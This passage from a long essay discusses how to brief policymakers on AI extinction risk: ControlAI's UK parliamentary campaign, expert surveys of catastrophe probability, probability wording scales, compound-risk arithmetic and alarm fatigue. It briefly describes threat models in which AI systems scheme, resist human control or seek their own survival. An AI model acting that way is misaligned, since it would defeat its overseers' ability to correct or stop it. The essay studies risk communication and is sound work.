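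People paid too little attention to the confidence intervals, so an imprecise result changed their beliefs almost as much as a precise one. They also updated more when results were better than they had expected. The researchers calculate that, in this setting, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give, and to be overconfident in that estimate, with a range of plausible values 31% narrower. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But the biases did not differ significantly between the groups, so a technical background did not protect against them.

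Respondents updated their beliefs more in line with Bayes' rule when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval. Giving the sample size is useful when presenting a trial of school meals, but it could mislead when presenting a survey of AI experts. Surveying thousands of experts instead of 50 measures their opinions more precisely but doesn't make those opinions more accurate.

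Evidence can also change what governments do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session at its convention. A presenter explained research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from a baseline of 32%. Averaged across everyone invited, that is an increase of about four points.

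In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, Hjort and colleagues showed some of them the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, officials shifted their beliefs towards the results, and shifted them more when the study was larger, but about a quarter did not change their beliefs at all. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, the researchers found little evidence that good news changed beliefs more than bad news.

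The mayors had an unusually easy decision. Reminder letters are cheap, randomised trials had shown that they work, a mayor can order them without anyone's permission, and the mayors trusted the organisation hosting the session. The measures open to an official who hears about loss of control are not cheap, have not been shown to work in randomised trials, and need other people's approval. Often, the official also has less reason to trust the organisation hosting the briefing.

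### ControlAI's campaign in the British parliament

ControlAI's briefings also last about 45 minutes and cover the risk of extinction. By 5 May 2026, 125 members of the UK's parliaments had signed its statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Its staff had held more than 160 meetings, up from over 140 when García Martínez published the second account of the briefings. These figures come from the Effective Altruism Forum assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of a group called Torchbearer Community.

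#### What the briefers do

García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction. The listener will ask how, and a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly. It works better to begin with the 2023 statement and its signatories, explain who the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and then ask what is worrying them. The risk is that the names alone persuade the listener. A legislator who signs because Hinton did has deferred to an expert, which may be sensible, but will have no answer when someone names an equally eminent scientist who disagrees.

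Briefers explain AI from the beginning, avoiding terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" and describing how developers train AI before saying that a system might scheme. They also want legislators to be able to repeat the argument, because a supporter cannot just tell a journalist that some nice people made a good pitch. García Martínez keeps about 80% of the pitch constant and uses the rest to try out new examples. Next steps have also come earlier in the conversation since a parliamentarian complained of going home aware but not knowing what to do.

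Briefers also bring evidence that voters care. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of UK respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. A legislator can take such a poll as a sign that raising the subject is politically safe, but not as evidence that the danger is real.

García Martínez doesn't take compliments at face value. Parliamentarians are polite and will not call a meeting a waste of time, so ControlAI looks for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or a signature.

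#### How to read the numbers

In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed the statement. The later assessment puts the rate at about 48.5%. The increase may not mean the briefings improved. The later figure leaves out politicians who supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without one. Legislators also had longer to decide, and by 2026 they could see that colleagues had signed without harm.

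The later figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If all 160 meetings had been with different, uncommitted politicians, a rate of 48.5% would produce about 78 signatures, not 125. Either dozens of people signed without being persuaded in a meeting, or some meetings included several politicians. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

Even the start date is uncertain. The first account gives "late 2024", the assessment gives December 2024, and García Martínez's second account dates the first briefings to September 2024. The dates may refer to different stages of outreach, because ControlAI first approached parliamentarians with a known interest in AI and only later wrote to others cold. The choice of date affects the assessment's main claim, that ControlAI's rate of recruiting parliamentarians was at or near the fastest among the campaigns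 examined. The rates below use the assessment's figures, with a second row for the earlier start.

| Campaign | Signatures | Months | Signatures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| ControlAI, from December 2024 | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| The People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI, from September 2024 | 125 | 20 | 6.3 |
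| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 3.7 |

None of these comparisons is exact. The Big Ask's supporters signed a Commons motion that committed them to little, while the People's Pledge signatories were all MPs, who are harder to recruit than peers. ControlAI has a better claim to efficiency, because it had about three people working on Parliament, started with no contacts and was raising a subject few politicians had heard of. The other campaigns concerned issues that voters already argued about.

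The evaluators disclose their conflict of interest, which lets readers allow for bias but doesn't replace an independent check. Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff helped to found it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. Much of the data came from ControlAI, and the assessment ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

The evaluators compared ControlAI with other campaigns, but they did not compare the legislators it had contacted with those it had not. That matters less here than it did for the veterans' advocate, because hardly any politician would have signed a statement about extinction unprompted. Before the campaign, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed one. ControlAI almost certainly caused most of the signatures, but it is much less clear that its explanations did, since some politicians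 signed by email without a briefing. Being asked, or seeing a colleague's name, may have been enough.

The statement's wording makes a signature even weaker evidence of understanding. Its first sentence says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The rest says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A legislator could sign out of fear of a hostile state's AI without knowing how developers might lose control of their own systems.

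#### From signatures to Parliament

Signatories' later actions are more informative. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction in January 2026. The peer who opened the one on 29 January thanked ControlAI for its support and denied being a Luddite (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Researchers can check whether the speaker in a debate like this explains how a catastrophe would happen or only repeats that experts are worried. They would also need to find out whether ControlAI helped with the wording.

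In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues tabled the amendment on last-resort powers, which Sobel drafted with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require the government to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Sobel has also introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by July, politicians in London were increasingly inclined to say it should. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and former MP, was leading the effort through ControlAI.

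This shows that a small group can get a neglected danger discussed in a national parliament within two years. ControlAI has had far less contact with the ministers who run departments. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and others who favour the technology. lgonza and a co-author could find about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, there were nearly nine meetings with industry for every one with anyone else.

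### Who gives the warning

In Camp and colleagues' experiment, legislators appeared to trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an advocate who knew the subject just as well. Expertise can help too. In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) invited almost 22,000 local officials in six countries to a webinar on cutting carbon emissions, and randomly varied the sender. About a quarter of the officials opened the invitation. European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click on a link when the invitation came from a climate scientist than when it came from a fellow politician. American officials were 4.2 points less likely to, but that difference could easily be chance, so the paper's abstract is too firm in saying that they responded negatively to scientists.

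The scientist's invitation did not make officials more likely to click through to an emissions-reduction pledge after the webinar. Pereira and colleagues also told some British and American officials how many local people supported climate action. On average, this made no detectable difference. Where local support was high, it increased interest among American officials but not British ones. ControlAI's national polls may therefore impress MPs less than García Martínez hopes.

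Expertise and neutrality matter because they affect how much officials can learn from a warning. If a source would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should not change anyone's mind. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, or odds of one to nine. A scientist would warn the official 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Because the warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, the official should raise the odds to three to nine, a probability of 25%. If a company would warn 60% of the time either way, because warnings attract investors, its warning should leave the official's estimate at 10%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any others.

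This is the sensible version of the argument that AI companies' warnings are marketing. It justifies giving a company's warning little weight, but not concluding that AI is safe, since the probability in the example stays at 10%. The marketing motive is also less clear than it seems, because warnings of extinction invite regulation that could cost a company a lot of money.

García Martínez's reply, that scientists and company staff give the same warning, is strongest for those who gave something up to speak out. Several members of OpenAI's safety teams resigned after losing trust in the company, and some staff of AI companies were willing to forfeit shares worth millions of dollars. Few people would give up that much money to promote a company they had left. Their sacrifice is strong evidence that they believe what they say, though they could still be wrong.

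An official can't judge the risk by counting the insiders who warn about it. Safety teams attract people who already worry about AI, and those who resign in protest are probably the most worried. Colleagues who think the danger is small have no reason to leave or call a journalist. Many of those who do speak have also worked together and read the same research. If each warning tripled the odds of catastrophe in an official's mind, four warnings would raise their estimate from 10% to 90%, even if all four rested on the same argument. An official will learn more by asking former employees what they saw that outsiders could not. First-hand knowledge of a failed safety test adds much more evidence than another statement of concern.

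People who reassure officials about AI have interests, as do people who warn them. Technology firms that lobby about AI's benefits expect to profit from them, and campaigns to prevent human extinction depend on donors who fear it. Briefers can at least disclose who funds them before anyone asks.

None of these field experiments tested whether admitting uncertainty makes a briefer more believable. García Martínez thinks that competence wins trust in Parliament, and that a confident performance makes people suspicious because everyone there is trying to influence them. Zelizer's briefings may hint at why. The caucus staffer explained one bill's flaws as readily as the others' merits, so legislators had some reason to think the advice depended on the facts. A ControlAI briefer ends every meeting with the same request, so has to show independence another way, such as by telling an MP which alarming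 story about AI is exaggerated.

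## Stating probabilities and expert disagreement

Briefers can express uncertainty in words or numbers, but words mislead people more than most speakers realise. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes a 1951 estimate he was partly responsible for at the agency's estimates office, which warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

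### What "unlikely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and the US intelligence agencies both give each probability phrase a numerical range. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the climate scale. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out the intelligence scale.

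| IPCC term | Range | US intelligence term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

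The scales conflict, so a 15% chance is "unlikely" in a climate report but "very unlikely" in an intelligence report. Both are also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. An 8% chance of human extinction is "very unlikely" on either scale. In ordinary speech, that phrase describes something you needn't plan for, even though most people would refuse to board a plane with an 8% chance of crashing.

Readers don't follow the scales that assign probabilities to words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and its lowest and highest possible values. Among people who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that fell wholly within the IPCC's, and 5% did so for "very unlikely".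 Among those who could open the IPCC's conversion table at any time, the figures were only slightly higher, at 6% and 7.5%. The test was strict, because an answer failed if either end of the range fell outside the IPCC's. But about half the ranges for "very unlikely" lay entirely outside the official one.

Budescu, Por and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test putting the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) reports almost 11,000 valid responses across 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most thought "very likely" meant about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014)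 gives the average reading of "very unlikely" as 41%, when the IPCC means less than 10%.

Adding the numbers roughly doubled the share of correct readings for those two phrases, from under a fifth to about a third, but most people still answered outside the printed range. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, partly blames the scale, whose cut-offs for the "very" terms are more extreme than in everyday usage. Some readers may also have reported their own opinion of the claim instead of the authors'.

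Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say “Not”*, reanalysed the 2009 data and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse. Some of the sentences were hard to follow, including one in which it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". "There is about a one in ten chance that this happens" is easier to understand than "this is unlikely".

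Numbers can mislead too, especially small ones. For its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it first gave examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked people to complete "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million. Most of these people evidently had no settled estimate and were influenced by how the question was asked. A briefer can reduce the problem by giving a figure in both forms, such as "5%, or one in 20". Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest stating the chance that the harm does not happen.

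### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how far the authors trust a finding. For example, you can be very sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but you might guess that a new party has a 50% chance of winning an election without having much idea. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how well experts agree (low, medium or high).

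US analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers can easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability". National Intelligence University (2024) notes that the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. Congress later required reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly.

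Under the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, the claim that people will lose control of AI would probably rate as limited evidence and low agreement. Authors are then expected to report those two ratings and explain what the outcome depends on. They may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. On a strict reading, nobody should publish a probability of AI catastrophe as a finding. But officials who hear no number will supply their own, which may be zero. Under the same guidance, authors are also expected to describe improbable outcomes that would be severe or irreversible. A reasonable compromise is to report numbers as the opinions of particular groups and to say that the evidence behind them is thin.

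The guidance recommends grading a conditional claim separately from its condition. Experts who disagree about whether anyone will build a system far more capable than people may still agree that such a system would be dangerous if its goals conflicted with ours. An official who hears only a combined estimate can't see that agreement.

### How far AI experts differ

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). A briefer could truthfully say either that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or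 that researchers put it at 16% on average.

Officials who ask chatbots will get a much narrower range of answers than researchers give. In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers probably reflect published opinion. An official who consults three chatbots may wrongly conclude that researchers have reached a consensus.

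The newest expert forecasts, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median forecast was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains an assistant to human workers, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

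Experts' estimates of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2026 answer different questions, so they don't show that the perceived risk doubled. The newer question includes catastrophes that most people survive, but excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die. It also sets a deadline and specifies how fast AI progresses. The experts who answered it also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The public's estimate was 35%.

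Estimates depend heavily on whom you ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with outstanding records on short-term questions, put it at 0.12%. A Harvard audience at a talk on the subject was more worried still, giving an average of 50.5% before the event began (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

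Individual experts' numbers are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An official who hears only "50%" and "70%" might think the two men were answering the same question and disagreed slightly.

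#### What the questions leave out

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, later regretted answering the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part and doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully. Grace replies that it is worth knowing whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

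One version of the question did name a mechanism. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, and the median rose to 10%, even though one route to disaster can't be more likely than all routes combined. Different researchers answered each version, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many of them, like the college graduates, were improvising, which supports Dietterich's doubts. Grace is right that the survey shows many researchers take the danger seriously, but an official should not treat the 5% as a measurement of that danger.

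A survey can appear to show little concern about existential risk if it doesn't ask how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (October 2025) that 3% of the 3,718 coded answers named existential risk. Malicious use came top with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because someone who worries most about misinformation may still see a 10% chance of extinction. The 3% may also understate concern about catastrophe, since another 4% named alignment and control, and some of those worried about malicious use may have had mass killing in mind. The survey is good evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't measure the probability they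 assign to a catastrophe.

### Why they differ

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Broadly, some saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Experts who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

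Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern may also lead people to read about safety. Roughly a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and they would probably both know the terms and worry about the risks. When Field had the experts read a short passage about AI, their opinions hardly changed.

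Briefers should also be careful with the paper's most quotable statistic. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast made about AI, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts or values. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the risk at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures appearing as problems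 do. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a self-modifying system forever, and that there would be no second chance.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the finding helps officials, who can ask each side what evidence would change its mind without having to decide which side has better values. Some evidence is already available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked predictions from the 2022 tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Their errors about test scores don't show that they were wrong about extinction, but do weaken any low estimate of extinction risk that depends on slow progress.

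### Adding up years and multiplying steps

Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. A minister might leave that for a successor. But the chance of avoiding it for ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance that it happens within ten years is 9.6%. Over thirty years it is 26%. The general formula is:

risk over n years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^n

This assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant. For AI, the yearly risk would probably change as systems became more capable and safeguards improved. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the thirty-year risk. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it still averages 1%, but the thirty-year risk falls to about 23%, because there is a 50% chance that no year carries any risk.

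People can also mistake an assumed yearly figure for an estimate. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction in order to make a calculation. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) describes how a research group called the Global Priorities Project presented the assumption as an estimate, and The Atlantic reported that the average person was more than five times as likely to die through extinction as on the road. Both published corrections. Briefers can make this mistake less likely by saying where a number came from.

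Experts can also split a forecast into steps, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. The figures below are invented.

| Step | More sceptical expert | More worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build a system that could resist human control | 50% | 80% |
| If they do, it has goals that conflict with people's | 30% | 50% |
| If it does, people fail to stop it before a catastrophe | 20% | 40% |
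| All three happen | 3% | 16% |

The sceptic's total is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the worried expert's is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of two at each step, but their totals differ by a factor of about five. An official who hears only 3% and 16% may think one of the experts is foolish.

The steps also show what a policy might achieve. If a law on emergency shutdowns halved the chance of failure at the last step, it would halve both totals, to 1.5% and 8%. The two experts might support the same law for that reason.

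Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a risk look too small. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance give a total of only 11%, so a sceptic can lower almost any forecast by splitting it into more steps. People also tend to forget that the steps are linked. A system capable enough to resist control would be harder to stop than an average one, and the last percentage has to reflect that. The total covers only this route to catastrophe and does not include the risk of deliberate misuse.

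### Four ways to present the disagreement

The sentence "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" hides the disagreement among more than a thousand people and omits that 5% is the median, not the mean. It is easy to remember and repeat, but an official who repeats it will look misinformed as soon as an expert says 0% or 50%.

"Estimates run from 0% to 70%" describes the spread accurately but doesn't show that half of the researchers said 5% or less. Some listeners will also mistake the range for a margin of error that more data would shrink, when it mostly reflects rival views of how AI will develop.

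Another option is to name the camps and give their reasons, as with LeCun and Yampolskiy. Officials can then question the reasons and see which ones new evidence supports. But this approach doesn't show how many experts are in each camp, and quoting two extreme spokespeople can hide the large middle group. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* did include a middle group. It said that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see it as a risk of modest likelihood that deserves attention because of its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the likelihood as unsettled. This is a sensible way to avoid false precision in a document that has to satisfy many governments. But "modest" is as vague as Kent's "serious possibility", and could mean 1% to one minister and 20% to another.

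Scenarios without numbers help officials prepare, because a department can ask what it would do in each case. But they don't indicate how likely each case is. The most vivid scenario may get the most attention, because people who picture a disaster clearly tend to neglect its probability.

In most briefings, it is best to name each camp and give its estimate with a date. A briefer might say: "In a 2023 project, forecasters who doubted the danger put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 0.1%, and experts who feared it said 20%. In a larger survey that year, the typical AI researcher said 5%. The first two groups disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve and whether we could recover from a failure. The evidence is thin on both sides." This takes less than half a minute to say but leaves out the differences between the two studies' questions, which belong in a written note.

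### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Briefers may leave out probabilities and expert disagreement for fear of seeming unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested whether this fear is justified. The 5,780 participants, some of them recruited through the BBC News website, read facts on subjects such as unemployment and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal hedges, such as saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust little or not at all.

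This is encouraging, but those ranges were narrow and described the present. Someone briefing policymakers on AI has to admit that experts disagree about the future, which may reduce trust more. Gustafson and Rice, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none.

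If a briefer doesn't mention that experts disagree and the official later hears it from someone else, such as a technology company's lobbyist, the official will start to wonder what else the briefer left out.

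## Repeated warnings, false alarms and the record of pandemic alerts

By late 2026, an official has probably heard many times that AI is dangerous but has not yet seen a catastrophe. It is hard to say whether this causes "alarm fatigue", partly because the term can mean four different things. People may stop trusting a source whose warnings turn out to be false. They may stop noticing a message they have heard too often, even if it is true. A war or a recession may leave them no room for another worry. Or they may lose interest, as people do with most public issues. Briefers can avoid the first problem by not giving false warnings, but they have no control over competing crises.

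### False alarms and trust

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) concluded that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. The study compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas where different proportions of warnings had been false. It estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people where that proportion was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. Deaths are better evidence than questionnaire answers, but areas with poor warning records may differ in ways the analysis missed.

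Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in 12 south-eastern states and compared their answers with each county's warning record. Neither the proportion of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had protected themselves. Respondents didn't know their county's record and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the false ones. But almost 90% of the warnings in a typical respondent's county had been false, so the survey mostly compared counties with high false-alarm rates to counties with even higher ones. An earlier survey that Lim and colleagues cite did find a link between a county's record and what people did.

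LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, varied the rate of false alarms in an experiment. Students played the manager of a town's roads and decided each night whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. Salting saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. The students received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salting. The share of its warnings that were false ranged from 53% at the least cautious setting to 68% at the most cautious.

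Trust rose a little as false alarms fell, but slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice or how well they decided. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, and the setting with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Telling people the probability of freezing did improve both their decisions and their willingness to take the advice. However, the students had 60 nights to learn from, and freezes were fairly common, while policymakers will have no comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

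### Why a good warning system is often wrong

Suppose a system monitors for a danger that is present on 1% of days. It detects 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm on 5% of safe days. Over 10,000 days, it warns on 90 of the 100 dangerous days and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15%, are correct.

People who live with this system may well think it useless, even though it catches nine out of ten dangers. To make half its warnings correct without missing more dangers, its designers would have to cut false alarms from 5% of safe days to about 0.9%, and to even less if the danger were rarer.

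A warning that will probably prove false may still be worth acting on. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, work out when an honest shepherd boy should call for help. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a false alarm costs $60. If a wolf eats three sheep worth $200 each, the village loses $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10% ($60 ÷ $600), even though as many as 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers will only keep coming if they understand beforehand that most alarms could be false.

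The same reasoning supports cheap precautions against AI, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, even if the danger is unlikely. It is less helpful with expensive measures against extinction, because if the loss is large enough, the formula justifies almost any precaution at almost any probability. Officials therefore also have to ask whether the precaution would work and what harm it might do.

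### Repetition and the colour-coded terror alerts

People can stop noticing even accurate warnings. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings, and found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Labels on consumer products raise a similar concern. But in the tornado survey, people in counties with many warnings were no less likely to say they had acted, which is evidence against assuming the same happens with warnings of grave dangers.

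In the best-known case of officials growing tired of warnings, the warnings were vague as well as repeated. In March 2002 the US government introduced a terror alert system with five colours, from green to red. By mid-2007 it had never gone below yellow, the middle level, and had risen to orange eight times. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) reports that Phoenix put its police on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones, and that Utah raised its own alert level the first time but then stopped because the warnings contained so little specific information.

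Americans still noticed the alerts. In March 2003, 73% could name the current colour, but polls that year found that only 9% had changed their routines in response. A rural sheriff couldn't learn from a national orange alert where an attack might come or what to do about it, and extra patrols cost money. One set of advice to businesses included installing caller ID. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted more detail about the type, place or time of the threat.

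By August 2004, 40% of Americans also thought that increases in the threat level were at least partly political. In February 2003 the administration had lowered the level to yellow partly so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. Tom Ridge, who had run the system, later recalled that his department had sometimes answered "For that?" when others pressed for an alert.

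Shapiro and Cohen blame the lack of any way to build or recover trust. Their evidence about local officials is anecdotal, but it fits the findings of a 2009 government task force. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*, the task force reported indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. By January 2011, the government was preparing to replace the colour-coded alerts, as Thomas and Ryan (2011) reported in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*.

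Britain at the time warned the public only of specific threats that people could do something about. In France, each alert level triggered planned measures. Shapiro and Cohen don't test whether these systems kept people's trust for longer, but neither country asked people to be more afraid without telling them what to do. A campaigner repeats the American mistake by telling an MP every few months that AI is getting more dangerous, with no new evidence or request.

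### Competing worries and fading interest

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Studies of the 2008 recession seemed to support this, since people became more doubtful about climate change as the economy got worse. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test of the idea.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents' ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures, and fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale on the fourth. After three months of lockdown, 55% still considered climate change the bigger threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets that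 mentioned "climate" had fallen by more than half.

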